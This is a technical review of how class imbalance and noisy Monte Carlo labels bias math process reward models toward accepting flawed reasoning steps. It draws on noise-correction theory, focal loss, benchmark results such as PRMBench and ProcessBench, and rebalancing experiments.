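*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) shows this pattern in an image dataset whose most common class has 100 times as many examples as its rarest. Adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rare classes from 26.1% to 31.4%. Accuracy on the common classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

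### When class weights stop mattering

All of this assumes that the classifier has to compromise between steps that look alike. A large network may not have to, because it can memorise its training set. Once it can fit every label, multiplying the loss on some examples no longer forces a trade-off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and recorded the share of test images that each network called a dog. The weights made a large difference early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share had no clear relation to them. Networks trained with different weights agreed on individual images 82% of the time, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

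Their explanation comes from a theorem about linear classifiers. If a line can separate the two classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy keeps increasing the size of the classifier's parameters, and the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss. The boundary approaches the line that leaves the widest margin on both sides. That line's position depends on where the nearest examples lie, so giving them more weight does not change it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later developed a formal theory of the same effect.

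An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect of the class weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions even after long training, and class weights did not undo the change. This suggests that discarding correct steps could have a more lasting effect than weighting wrong ones, though it leaves less data for training.

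This result is probably less of a problem for step classifiers than it sounds. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually train BERT for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Li and colleagues train on each solution only once, so their classifier has had no chance to memorise a label before training on it. Class weights should therefore still move the decision boundary, though they would become less reliable with many passes over a small dataset.

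Memorisation is also a problem when labels are wrong. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, no rule could perfectly separate the true classes any longer, but the network could still fit the training set and the weights still had little effect. A classifier that fits such a training set has also learned the wrong labels.

### How the any-of-eight rule creates errors

A hard Monte Carlo label from eight continuations is "correct" with probability $1-(1-v)^8$, where $v$ is the chance that one continuation succeeds. Li and colleagues train on a dataset with 16 continuations per step, so the exponent there is 16.

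| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Label "correct", 8 continuations | Label "correct", 16 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

In the earlier example, the wrong step has a success rate of 10% and the correct step has a success rate of 20%. Going from 8 to 16 continuations lowers the chance that the correct step is labelled as wrong from 17% to 3%, but raises the chance that the wrong step is labelled as correct from 57% to 81%.

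A stricter rule that requires two successes out of eight lowers the chance of an overestimated label in this example from 57% to 19%, but raises the chance of an underestimated one from 17% to 50%. No rule based on counting successes can do well on both steps, because success rates of 10% and 20% are hard to tell apart from only eight attempts. If a correct step and a wrong step have the same $v$, their labels have the same distribution.

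With soft labels, the best score is the average of $v$ over steps that look alike. The classifier would score these two steps 0.1 and 0.2, which ranks them correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects both. Hard labels therefore tend to make the classifier accept flawed steps, while soft labels can make it reject correct steps in problems that are difficult for the completer.

### Noise that depends only on the class

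The simplest model of label noise assumes that all steps in a class are equally likely to be mislabeled. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, analyzes this model. Let $\rho_+$ be the chance that a correct step is labeled "wrong", and $\rho_-$ the chance that a wrong step is labeled "correct". The two must add up to less than 1, because at exactly 1 the labels carry no information, and above 1 they are negatively correlated with the true classes.

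Suppose $\rho_-$ is 0.57, as if the completer recovered from every wrong step 10% of the time, and $\rho_+$ is 0.05. The second figure would arise, for example, if 30% of correct steps had a success rate of 20% and the completer always succeeded from the rest. If $q$ is the true probability that a step is correct, the probability that its label is "correct" is

$$\tilde q=(1-\rho_+)\,q+\rho_-\,(1-q)=0.57+0.38\,q.$$

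Cross-entropy training moves the classifier's output toward $\tilde q$, because it uses the noisy labels rather than the true classes. A step that is certainly wrong gets a score of 0.57, and one that is certainly correct gets 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier therefore accepts every step, even if it can recognise every error.

The noise preserves the order of the scores, because $\tilde q$ rises with $q$. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which studies a problem in gamma-ray astronomy, concludes that only the threshold remains to be found. Classifiers trained on noisy and clean labels have the same trade-offs between false positives and false negatives. In the example, a true probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.76, so moving the threshold to 0.76 recovers the decisions that training on clean labels would have given.

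Natarajan and colleagues show that weights can do the same during training. They multiply the loss on examples with negative labels by $\alpha$ and on those with positive labels by $1-\alpha$, and prove that the right choice is

$$\alpha=\frac{1-\rho_++\rho_-}{2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.76, so a "wrong" label should count about 3.2 times as much as a "correct" one. This weight does not depend on class balance, so it would be the same if half the steps were wrong.

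Natarajan and colleagues also give a corrected loss whose average over the noisy labels equals the loss on the true ones. With these noise rates, each "wrong" label contributes 2.5 times the usual loss for a wrong step, minus 1.5 times the loss for a correct step. Both methods need the noise rates or a way of tuning for them, and neither restores the lost information. Their guarantee for the corrected loss weakens in proportion to $1/(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)$, so a developer would need roughly seven times as much data to keep it as tight as with clean labels.

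Label noise can change the ranking of whole solutions even when it leaves the ranking of individual steps intact. Suppose a developer scores each solution by multiplying its step scores. A ten-step solution with one step that is certainly wrong scores $0.95^9\times0.57$, or 0.36. A flawless 20-step solution scores $0.95^{20}$, which is also 0.36. Taking the lowest step score instead gives 0.57 and 0.95. With clean labels and a perfect classifier, both methods would give 0 and 1, so the choice between them matters more when the labels are noisy.

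### Rebalancing noisy labels

With the same noise rates, the labels on the 1,000 steps look like this on average.

| | Label "correct" | Label "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 807.5 | 42.5 | 850 |
| Wrong steps | 85.5 | 64.5 | 150 |
| Total | 893 | 107 | 1,000 |

Only 107 steps are labeled "wrong", and about 40% of them are actually correct. Even a small error rate on the large class can mislabel enough steps to make up a large share of the small class. The noise also makes the imbalance look worse, with a ratio of 8.3 to 1 in the labels when the true ratio is 5.7 to 1.

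Balancing these labels means counting each "wrong" label 8.3 times. This raises the 128 mistaken labels' share of the total weight in the loss from 13% to 25%, and most of that 25% comes from the 42.5 correct steps labeled "wrong".

With unlimited data, this does no harm as long as the noise depends only on the class, because the two distortions cancel. The weights move the boundary to a noisy score of 0.893, which corresponds to a true probability of exactly 0.85, the same boundary that balancing clean labels would give.

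With limited data, however, the classifier has to judge many kinds of step from a few examples each. If a kind of step occurs 20 times and is always correct, on average one of the 20 will be labeled "wrong", but about one time in 13, three or more will be. With three, the unweighted score is 17/20, or 0.85, and the classifier accepts such steps. After balancing, the three mistaken labels count as much as 25 correct ones, so the score falls to 0.40 and the classifier rejects the steps. Without the weights, the score would fall to 0.5 only if at least half of the 20 labels were mistaken, which almost never happens at these rates.

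Rebalancing therefore makes the classifier more sensitive to errors in the rarer label. Whether this harm outweighs the benefit of the lower threshold depends on the amount of data and how clean the "wrong" labels are. The training experiments on rebalancing test this.

### Focal loss

Focal loss approaches imbalance differently, by reducing the weight of examples that the classifier already gets right. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for finding objects in images, where almost every candidate region is easily recognisable background. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled class, the loss is

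$$-(1-p)^\gamma\log p.$$

With $\gamma=0$ this loss is the cross-entropy. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the loss on easy examples, which Lin and colleagues say keeps the vast number of easy negatives from overwhelming the detector. Their detector was more accurate than the slower two-stage systems of the time.

Suppose a step classifier has learned to give correct steps a score of 0.95. If such a step is labeled "correct", $p$ is 0.95 and the cross-entropy is 0.051. If it is mislabeled "wrong", $p$ is 0.05 and the cross-entropy is 3.0, about 58 times as much. Focal loss with $\gamma=2$ multiplies this ratio by $(0.95/0.05)^2=361$, raising it to about 21,000. The gradient with respect to the logit is 19 times as large for the mislabeled step under cross-entropy, and about 3,000 times as large under focal loss.

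The focal loss gives more weight to examples whose scores disagree with their labels, whether those examples are hard or mislabelled. As the classifier improves, its training concentrates more on the wrong labels. If the classifier gave every correct step a score of 0.95 and every wrong step 0.05, the 128 mistaken labels would account for 90% of the total cross-entropy and more than 99.9% of the focal loss.

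Focal loss does not correct the threshold by itself either. It treats the two classes alike, so if half of the steps with a certain appearance have the label "correct", the best score is 0.5, just as with cross-entropy. Other scores move closer to 0.5. With $\gamma=2$ and unlimited data, the range of scores in the noise example shrinks from 0.57–0.95 to about 0.53–0.75, so the classifier still accepts every step at a threshold of 0.5. A developer has to add class weights to move the boundary, which brings back the problem of the previous section. Any benefit of focal loss without class weights must come from how training proceeds with limited data and time.

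### How noise changes the gradient

Li and colleagues ask how label noise affects each training update. They treat the classifier as a logistic regression on a vector $\phi$ that represents the step. The gradient for a step with label $Y$ is the score minus the label, times $\phi$. If the classifier has already reached the ideal parameters, its score is $q$ and the clean labels pull it up and down equally, so the average gradient is zero. The average squared length is

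$$q(1-q)\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

It is largest for steps with $q$ near one half. Li and colleagues take it as a measure of how informative a step is, which agrees with the standard statistical measure, Fisher information. If each label flips with probability $\eta$, whatever its class, the average squared length becomes

$$\left[(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta\right]\lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

Label noise shrinks the part of the bracket that depends on the step and adds a constant part. For a step with $q=0.95$, a flip rate of 10% raises the bracket from 0.048 to 0.129, so the gradient is 2.7 times as large by this measure, and the Fisher information falls to about a quarter of its clean value. For a step with $q=0.5$, the bracket stays at 0.25 because both labels remain equally likely after flipping. Noise therefore adds most to the gradients of clear steps, which would otherwise be small.

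At a flip rate of 25%, the bracket is 0.25 for every step, whether clear or doubtful.

Part of the extra gradient is systematic. The average noisy gradient is $\eta(2q-1)\phi$, which is zero only at $q=0.5$. With a flip rate of 10%, this bias lowers a score of 0.95 towards 0.86. Averaging over more steps reduces the random part of the noise but not this bias.

Li and colleagues use the formula to explain why their classifier did nearly as well with a random quarter of the data. They bound the classifier's excess error by one term that shrinks with the number of labels and another that shrinks with the number of updates. Noise enlarges the second term, and if that term dominates, extra labels add little. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the constants in the bound, and an upper bound cannot show which term dominates in practice. Repetitive training problems could produce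 the same plateau even without label noise.

The formula also assumes symmetric noise, whereas the any-of-$N$ rule produces very different error rates on correct and wrong steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real noise varies from step to step. Their second model estimates the probability that a step with $k$ successes out of 16 has a low true success rate, and they prove that this probability falls as $k$ rises. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand and "low" means below 25%, the probability is 95% after one success and about 1% after eight, even though both steps get the same hard label.

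If a developer discards positive labels with few successes, some mislabelled errors will go, and so will some correct steps in difficult problems.

### When noise depends on the step

The reassuring results about thresholds and rankings assume that the noise depends only on the class. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) concludes more generally that the damage depends on how the noise is distributed over the features. Ding and colleagues' audit of Monte Carlo labels found that underestimated labels cluster on questions the completer rarely solves. The question is part of the classifier's input, so the classifier can learn this pattern.

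The 5% error rate on correct steps is an average over 255 steps in hard problems, each with a 17% chance of being labelled "wrong", and 595 easier ones with no label errors. If the classifier can distinguish the two kinds, it scores the hard ones at 0.83 and the easy ones close to 1. If it can also recognise wrong steps, it scores them at 0.57. Every correct step then ranks above every wrong one, and a threshold of 0.7 would separate the classes without error.

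But the label counts are the same as before, and balancing them moves the boundary to 0.893. The classifier then rejects all 255 correct steps in hard problems. With the same overall error rates, the balancing weights that gave the right boundary under class-conditional noise produce an FNR of 30% here.

The classifier can also rank steps wrongly. Suppose some wrong steps are slips in easy problems, and the completer recovers from them half the time. Almost all of these steps (99.6%) get the label "correct", so the classifier learns to score them above correct steps in hard problems, at 0.996 against 0.83. Soft labels give the same wrong order, at 0.5 against 0.2. Changing the threshold or shifting the logits by a constant does not change the order of the scores, and with enough data, class weights don't change it either. Correcting the order requires information about the individual labels,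 such as how often the completer solves the problem from scratch or whether a judge also finds an error.

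## What benchmarks show about accepting flawed steps

Class imbalance and overestimated labels should both make a step classifier more likely to accept flawed steps, at least at a threshold of 0.5. Most released classifiers do err in that direction, but some err towards rejecting correct steps, and a few err in different directions on different tests.

### Accuracy on correct and wrong steps

Agrawal and colleagues list the accuracy of five models on each class of step in PRMBench.

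| Model | Type | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step classifier | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | Step classifier | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | Generative PRM | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | Generative PRM | 52.3% | 73.9% |

The first model, the smaller of two step classifiers that Zhang and colleagues released in early 2025, accepts 69% of the wrong steps, and ReasonEval-7B accepts 79%. The generative PRMs output a text verdict instead of a score.

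The full PRMBench results show the same tendency in a larger group of models. Song and colleagues tested 14 open-source PRMs, and 13 of them were more accurate on correct steps than on wrong ones. Average accuracy was 82.4% on correct steps and 35.5% on wrong ones.

GenPRM-7B mostly makes the opposite mistake, rejecting correct steps. Given 1,000 steps, 850 of them correct, Qwen's 7B classifier would accept 104 of the 150 wrong steps and reject 39 correct ones. GenPRM would accept only 39 wrong steps but reject 406 correct ones. Averaging the accuracy on correct steps with the accuracy on wrong steps gives 63% for both models. GenPRM's PRMScore is much lower (50.5 against 65.5) because most steps in PRMBench are correct and nearly four in five of the steps GenPRM rejects would be correct.

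The most recent result that reports correct and wrong steps separately is for a version of Qwen's 7B classifier that Agrawal and colleagues retrained in 2026. It accepts 87.3% of correct steps but still accepts 47.1% of wrong ones.

Other recent work is harder to use here because it reports only a combined score, F1, which does not show whether a classifier tends to accept flawed steps or reject correct ones. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports an average ProcessBench F1 of 27.7 for a classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels, about the same as the released Monte Carlo classifiers of early 2025. Classifiers with similar F1 scores can behave very differently. On OlympiadBench, for instance, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and EurusPRM-Stage2 have F1 scores of 24.8 and 21.2, but the first accepts 71% of flawless solutions and the second only 18%.

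### Models that lean towards rejection

*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a step classifier that rejects too much. It has 2,995 flawed solutions, sorted by the kind of reasoning that contains the error, such as breaking a problem into parts or drawing a conclusion. GPT-4o inserted the errors into correct solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that each altered solution contained the intended type of error.

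| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.7% | 93.0% |
| Math-Shepherd | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 62.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.9% | 63.1% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 69.0% |

Skywork-PRM-7B rejects more than three quarters of the correct steps, but this may reflect the test software more than the classifier. PRMBench reports two incompatible results for the same model. It scores 88.5% on correct steps and 42.7% on wrong ones in the full results, but 30.1% and 79.7% in a shorter comparison. Li and colleagues ran the classifiers with PRMBench's toolkit, and their figures resemble the second result. A different threshold, or a different way of turning scores into decisions, could reverse the bias.

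Math-Shepherd leans slightly towards rejecting steps on PRMBench, where it accepts 51.5% of correct steps and rejects 61.1% of wrong ones, but leans towards accepting them on Socratic-PRMBench. Li and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd tends to report errors earlier than they occur, whereas Qwen's classifier and o3-mini tend to report them late.

A classifier can reject most flawless solutions and still be more likely to accept a wrong step than to reject a correct one. EurusPRM-Stage2, which gets its step scores from a model trained only on labels for whole solutions, appears to be an example. It accepts just 19.1% of flawless solutions on Omni-MATH, but even a modest false alarm rate adds up over many steps. If a solution has eight steps and mistakes are independent, a model that accepts 81% of correct steps would accept about 19% of flawless solutions. EurusPRM-Stage2 also locates 23.1%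 of first errors. If a typical first error is at step 4, the model has a 54% chance of accepting the three correct steps before it, so it would have to reject the wrong step about 43% of the time. On these assumptions, it accepts 57% of wrong steps (its FPR) and rejects only 19% of correct ones (its FNR).

### Flawed solutions with right answers

When a flawed solution reaches the correct final answer, a classifier cannot use that answer to detect the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested classifiers separately on the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind.

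Their 7B classifier located the first error in 53.9% of cases, and their 72B classifier in 58.1%. The next best open-source PRM they tested, at 38.2%, was one they had trained on PRM800K for comparison. The best from another developer was Skywork-PRM-7B, at 27.8%.

These averages give equal weight to four problem sets, although GSM8K contributes only seven solutions. If every solution counts equally, Qwen's two classifiers score 56% and 66%, and Skywork-PRM-7B falls to 17%.

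On Omni-MATH, Qwen's 7B classifier fails to locate the first error in 44% of flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Some of these failures are false alarms on earlier steps. The classifier also wrongly flags a step in 17% of flawless solutions. If false alarms are no more common before the first error than in a flawless solution, the classifier must accept the first error in at least 27% of those flawed solutions.

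Monte Carlo labels encourage a classifier to predict success. A classifier that has learned to do so should have particular trouble with flawed solutions that reach the right answer, because predicting success from their steps is reasonable even if one step is wrong. The results for MATH fit this account. The table shows how often each classifier locates the first error in all flawed solutions and in the 94 that reach the right answer.

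| Classifier | Training labels | All flawed solutions | With right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 21.4% | 18.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 21.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 18.9% | 9.6% |
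| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 18.0% | 12.8% |

Of the six classifiers, only the four trained on Monte Carlo labels are worse at locating errors when the final answer is right. The evidence is limited, because 94 solutions is a small sample and the pattern mostly disappears on Omni-MATH. On that benchmark, three of the four do about equally well whether the answer is right or wrong, although none locates more than 15% of the errors in either case.

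### What counts as a wrong step

PRMBench's broad definition of an error raises the FPR of classifiers that check only whether a step is correct. Qwen's 7B classifier rejects just 3.5% of redundant steps and 16.3% of circular ones, but 43.3% of steps that contradict established facts. ReasonEval-7B, which was also designed to assess redundancy, rejects 25.1% of redundant steps.

Redundant and circular steps make up a little over a quarter of the wrong steps in PRMBench. Without them, Qwen's 7B classifier would reject about 38% of wrong steps instead of 31%, and the 72B version about 47% instead of 39%. Counting them as wrong therefore explains some of the high FPR, but the 7B classifier would still accept more than 60% of the remaining wrong steps.

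Some steps in the other categories are also wrong only in a broad sense. One problem in PRMBench is to find the product of four terms. The altered solution correctly simplifies it to a product of squared sines, then detours through the formula for a sum of sines. The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but steps 9 to 11 state the formula and apply it correctly. The first false equation is in step 12, which in effect takes the sine of 45 degrees to be 1. Step 14 contains the true statement that the detour does not help.

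ReasonEval-7B scores steps 9 to 11 between 67 and 79 out of 100, and scores the false equation 49. PRMBench counts it as a mistake when ReasonEval-7B accepts the true but irrelevant steps. Math-Shepherd scores the false equation 74, which is harder to defend than accepting a true but irrelevant step.

The inserted errors are not always valid. Song and colleagues had volunteers check a tenth of the benchmark, and the volunteers judged just over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable. Some of the altered steps that classifiers accept may therefore not contain errors, though invalid alterations are too rare to explain an FPR of 69%.

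ProcessBench contains errors that language models made themselves. Qwen's 7B classifier fails to locate 28% of them on GSM8K and 45% on Omni-MATH, and these rates are upper bounds on its FPR on first errors. On PRMBench, it accepts 62% of first errors overall, but only 44% in the category for statements that contradict established facts. The results on the two benchmarks are therefore much closer for similar errors than they are overall.

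Newer papers add other definitions of the label. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels each step by whether the step itself is correct. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* counts every step after the first error as wrong in its evaluation, so step 4 of the coat solution, which adds correctly but uses a wrong number, would be an error. A classifier's FPR can change between tests that use different definitions, even if its scores stay the same.

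### Thresholds and overlapping data

Qwen's 7B classifier and GPT-4o have FPRs of 69% and 42%, but different thresholds may explain much of this gap. If the classifier's evidence follows the normal distributions assumed in the previous section, a stricter threshold that lowered its accuracy on correct steps to GPT-4o's 82.9% would raise its accuracy on wrong steps to about 59%, close to GPT-4o's 58.2%. Under this assumption, the two models are about equally good at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

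The real scores may not follow these distributions. If the classifier gives most redundant steps scores close to 1, a moderate change in the threshold won't catch them. The threshold also doesn't explain every difference. Assuming the scores do follow these distributions, Qwen's classifier would reject about 87% of wrong steps if it accepted as few correct steps as GenPRM, which rejects 74%.

Researchers set thresholds in different ways. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the scoring method and threshold that give each model its best F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) leaves the decisions of binary classifiers unchanged, but for models that output other kinds of score, it uses the threshold with the best F1 on MATH. Part of any difference between these two groups of models could therefore come from the tuning.

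The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) avoids the problem because it does not require a threshold. It measures how often a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* uses it to compare types of automatic label. But a good ROC-AUC does not guarantee a low FPR in use, because the developer still has to choose a threshold.

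Training and test data can also overlap. PRMBench takes its original solutions from both the training and test parts of PRM800K, so a classifier trained on PRM800K may have been trained on many of the unaltered steps with positive labels. Pisano and Navigli exclude such classifiers from their PRMBench comparison. The overlap could raise accuracy on correct steps, and perhaps make a classifier more likely to accept altered steps that resemble its training data. It also makes the improvement that Agrawal and colleagues report harder to interpret, since they retrained Qwen's classifier on pairs of steps from PRM800K.

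### Whether imbalance or noise is the cause

The PRMBench results are consistent with an effect of class imbalance. The error-detecting classifier in the previous section was trained on clean labels, 85% of them positive. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 69% of wrong steps and rejected 3% of correct ones. Qwen's 7B classifier accepted 69% of wrong steps and rejected 5% of correct ones. But a classifier trained on balanced data with many overestimated labels could produce the same figures.

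Prompted judges also lean toward accepting steps, even though they are not trained as step classifiers. All eleven that Song and colleagues tested were more accurate on correct steps than on wrong ones, and so were all four in Socratic-PRMBench. Imbalance in step-level training data cannot directly explain this. Judges may be better at following a plausible argument than at noticing its flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro had confirmed the flaws in Socratic-PRMBench when it was given the type of error to look for, but it rejected only 62.8% of the wrong steps when it was tested as a judge.

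Weaker judges may accept flawed steps simply because accepting is their default answer. MetaMath-7B accepted 90.9% of correct steps and rejected 9.1% of wrong ones, exactly what a model would score if it accepted 90.9% of all steps at random. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could hardly tell correct steps from flawed ones in two categories. It accepted nearly everything in the category for statements that contradict established facts, and it rejected about 70% of the steps in the redundancy category, whether they were redundant or not.

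The results for judges do not rule out class imbalance as a cause of step classifiers accepting flawed steps, since the two kinds of model can make the same mistake for different reasons. Developers usually build step classifiers from language models that may already tend to accept plausible steps, and training on mostly positive labels could strengthen that tendency.

The effect of label noise is equally hard to isolate. Zhang and colleagues trained their released classifiers only on solutions for which Monte Carlo sampling and a judge agreed on the first error, and both classifiers still accept most of the wrong steps in PRMBench. Consensus filtering is therefore not enough to prevent this. But it keeps any flawed step that both sources accept, so many overestimated labels may remain, and it does not balance the classes.

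Classifiers trained on the same data can behave differently. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B passes 73.0% of flawless Omni-MATH solutions and locates 14.2% of the errors in flawed ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the Math-Shepherd data, their classifier passed 95.0% of the flawless solutions and located 4.0% of the errors. The difference must come from something other than the labels, such as the base model, the training procedure or the threshold.

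According to Zhang and colleagues, Qwen's released classifier was trained on automatic labels that had passed consensus filtering, and a separate model was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Li and colleagues therefore appear to credit the wrong training data when they suggest that Qwen's classifier beats Math-Shepherd on Socratic-PRMBench because it was trained on PRM800K.

Many released PRMs and judges are therefore biased towards accepting flawed steps, but not all are, and the size of the bias depends on the test. Comparing released models cannot show how much of the bias comes from class imbalance or label noise, because the models differ in their base model, labels, threshold and often their definition of an error. Measuring either effect requires training the same model on the same solutions and changing only the class balance or the source of the labels.

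## Training experiments that rebalance correct and wrong steps

A clean test of class imbalance would train the same model twice on the same labels, changing only the ratio of correct to wrong steps. Few experiments do this. Most also change something else, leave out the unbalanced version, or use an evaluation that would miss the expected effect.

### Repeating and adding wrong steps

The simplest remedy is oversampling, which shows the classifier wrong steps more often. In the Athena experiments, Wang and colleagues repeated solutions 2, 5 or 10 times if they contained a wrong step. They trained the classifier on Athena-5K and tested it on MathVista, a set of 1,000 mathematical questions with images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated eight solutions to each question, and the classifier picked the one whose lowest step score was highest.

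| Times each flawed solution appears | MathVista accuracy, Best-of-8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% |
| 2 | 75.2% |
| 5 | 75.2% |
| 10 | 74.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that slight oversampling helps, and they double the number of flawed solutions in their other experiments. But the gain of 0.4 points is only four of the 1,000 questions. The standard error of a 75% accuracy on that many questions is 1.4 points, although this overstates the uncertainty in the comparison because all four classifiers were tested on the same questions and the accuracies are averages over five runs.

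A fairer estimate counts only the random variation in which eight solutions the model writes. Suppose this variation determines whether a fifth of the questions are answered correctly, with even odds for each. The average of five runs then has a standard error of 0.3 points, and the difference between two classifiers has a standard error of about 0.45 points if each is given fresh solutions. The gain is no larger than this second figure. On a second benchmark, WeMath, doubling produced an even smaller gain, from 46.2 to 46.4. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs, which would add to the uncertainty.

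Best-of-8 is also a poor test of oversampling. If repeating wrong steps lowers every score by the same amount on the logit scale, as it should in theory, the solution with the highest minimum score stays the same. The FPR at a threshold of 0.5 could therefore fall a long way without changing the MathVista result. A benchmark with step labels, such as VisualProcessBench, would show the difference, but Wang and colleagues report a score on it only for their final classifier.

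Repeating whole solutions also repeats the correct steps in them. Wrong steps make up 21% of the labels in Athena-5K. If flawed solutions contained half of all the steps, including each flawed solution twice would raise that share to 28%, and including it ten times would raise it to 38%. More copies could never raise it above 42%.

Collecting new wrong steps avoids some of the drawbacks of copying existing ones. *PSPO* used both methods, starting by adding solutions from weaker models. Correct steps still outnumbered wrong ones by two to one, so the researchers also copied the neutral and wrong steps.

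| | Correct | Neutral | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by people | 20,664 (60%) | 3,436 (10%) | 10,110 (30%) |
| After copying | 16,587 (38%) | 11,072 (25%) | 16,236 (37%) |

The totals are consistent with a training set that uses four fifths of the labelled steps and includes each wrong step twice and each neutral step four times. The classifier, a BERT model, was trained for ten passes through this set, so it was trained on each neutral step about 40 times. With that much repetition, the classifier may memorise its training examples, and memorisation weakened the effect of class weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

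New steps from a weaker model give the classifier more kinds of error to learn from, but they also carry a risk that copied steps do not. If most wrong steps come from the weaker model and most correct steps from a stronger one, the classifier can reduce its loss by recognising the weaker model's writing style, which does not help it find errors in the stronger model's solutions.

*PSPO* states that a robust reward model needs balanced labels, but its ablations do not compare the balanced classifier with an unbalanced one. They instead test the formula that turns step scores into a reward.

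### Class weights and focal loss

The medical error detector by Zhao and colleagues uses class weights. It is a small network that reads a language model's internal activations after each step and estimates the probability of a factual error. Of its 4,348 training steps, 26% contain an error, and each step with an error counts three times in the loss. With this weight, the detector should flag a step once the unweighted probability of an error passes 25%.

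The detector leans towards rejecting steps, whereas most released step classifiers lean towards accepting them. On held-out exam questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it catches 86% of the wrong steps (an FPR of 14%, where a false positive is a wrong step accepted as correct), but only half of the steps it flags are wrong. The test contains 944 correct and 539 wrong steps, so the detector rejects about 48% of the correct ones.

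It is unknown how much of this comes from the weight. Zhao and colleagues say that their results are robust for weights from 2 to 5, but they do not specify which results or give an unweighted result alongside this claim. Their main measure is ROC-AUC, which should hardly change if the weights only move the threshold. The FPR and FNR at a fixed threshold should change substantially, because a weight of 2 puts the boundary at an error probability of 33% and a weight of 5 puts it at 17%.

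A better-controlled comparison comes from models that write critiques of whole answers. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. This setting has the opposite imbalance, with more wrong solutions than correct ones. They compared random sampling, the same sampling with larger rewards for correct verdicts on the rarer class, and a filter that keeps one correct and one wrong solution per question.

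| Method | Average accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 74.9% |
| Random sampling with reweighted rewards | 77.4% |
| One correct and one wrong solution per question | 78.6% |

The test sets contain equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so a model can't score well by favouring one verdict. The three methods ranked in the same order on all five test sets. This is reasonable evidence that balance helps a model that judges solutions, although another difference between the training runs could affect all five results.

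The filter's extra 1.2 points may not come from balance. The filter also drops questions on which the model's solutions are all correct or all wrong, and it pairs each wrong solution with a correct one for the same question. A model trained on such pairs can't use the question's difficulty to predict whether a solution is correct.

Neither these experiments nor the contrastive training experiments below test focal loss, so they don't show how it affects step classifiers. Its success in object detection may not carry over, because it puts a lot of weight on mislabelled steps. A direct test would train one classifier with cross-entropy and another with focal loss on the same step labels, then compare them at the same FNR.

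### Training on pairs of steps

Contrastive training teaches a classifier to judge which of two steps is better, rather than whether a single step is correct. Agrawal and colleagues call their version PRISM. *OC-PRM*, an earlier account of the work by Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, explicitly presents the added negative examples as a way to rebalance the data.

Each training example consists of a problem, the steps so far, and two candidates for the next step, one correct and one wrong. If the classifier gives them scores of $r^+$ and $r^-$, the loss is

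$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the loss that developers commonly use to train reward models on human preferences between whole answers.

Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a correct step with a score of 0.85 and a subtly wrong one with 0.80. The cross-entropy loss is 0.16 for the first and 1.61 for the second, so training mainly pushes the wrong step's score towards 0. They argue that this can also lower the scores of correct steps that resemble the wrong one. The pairwise loss is 0.67 and depends only on the 0.05 gap between the two scores.

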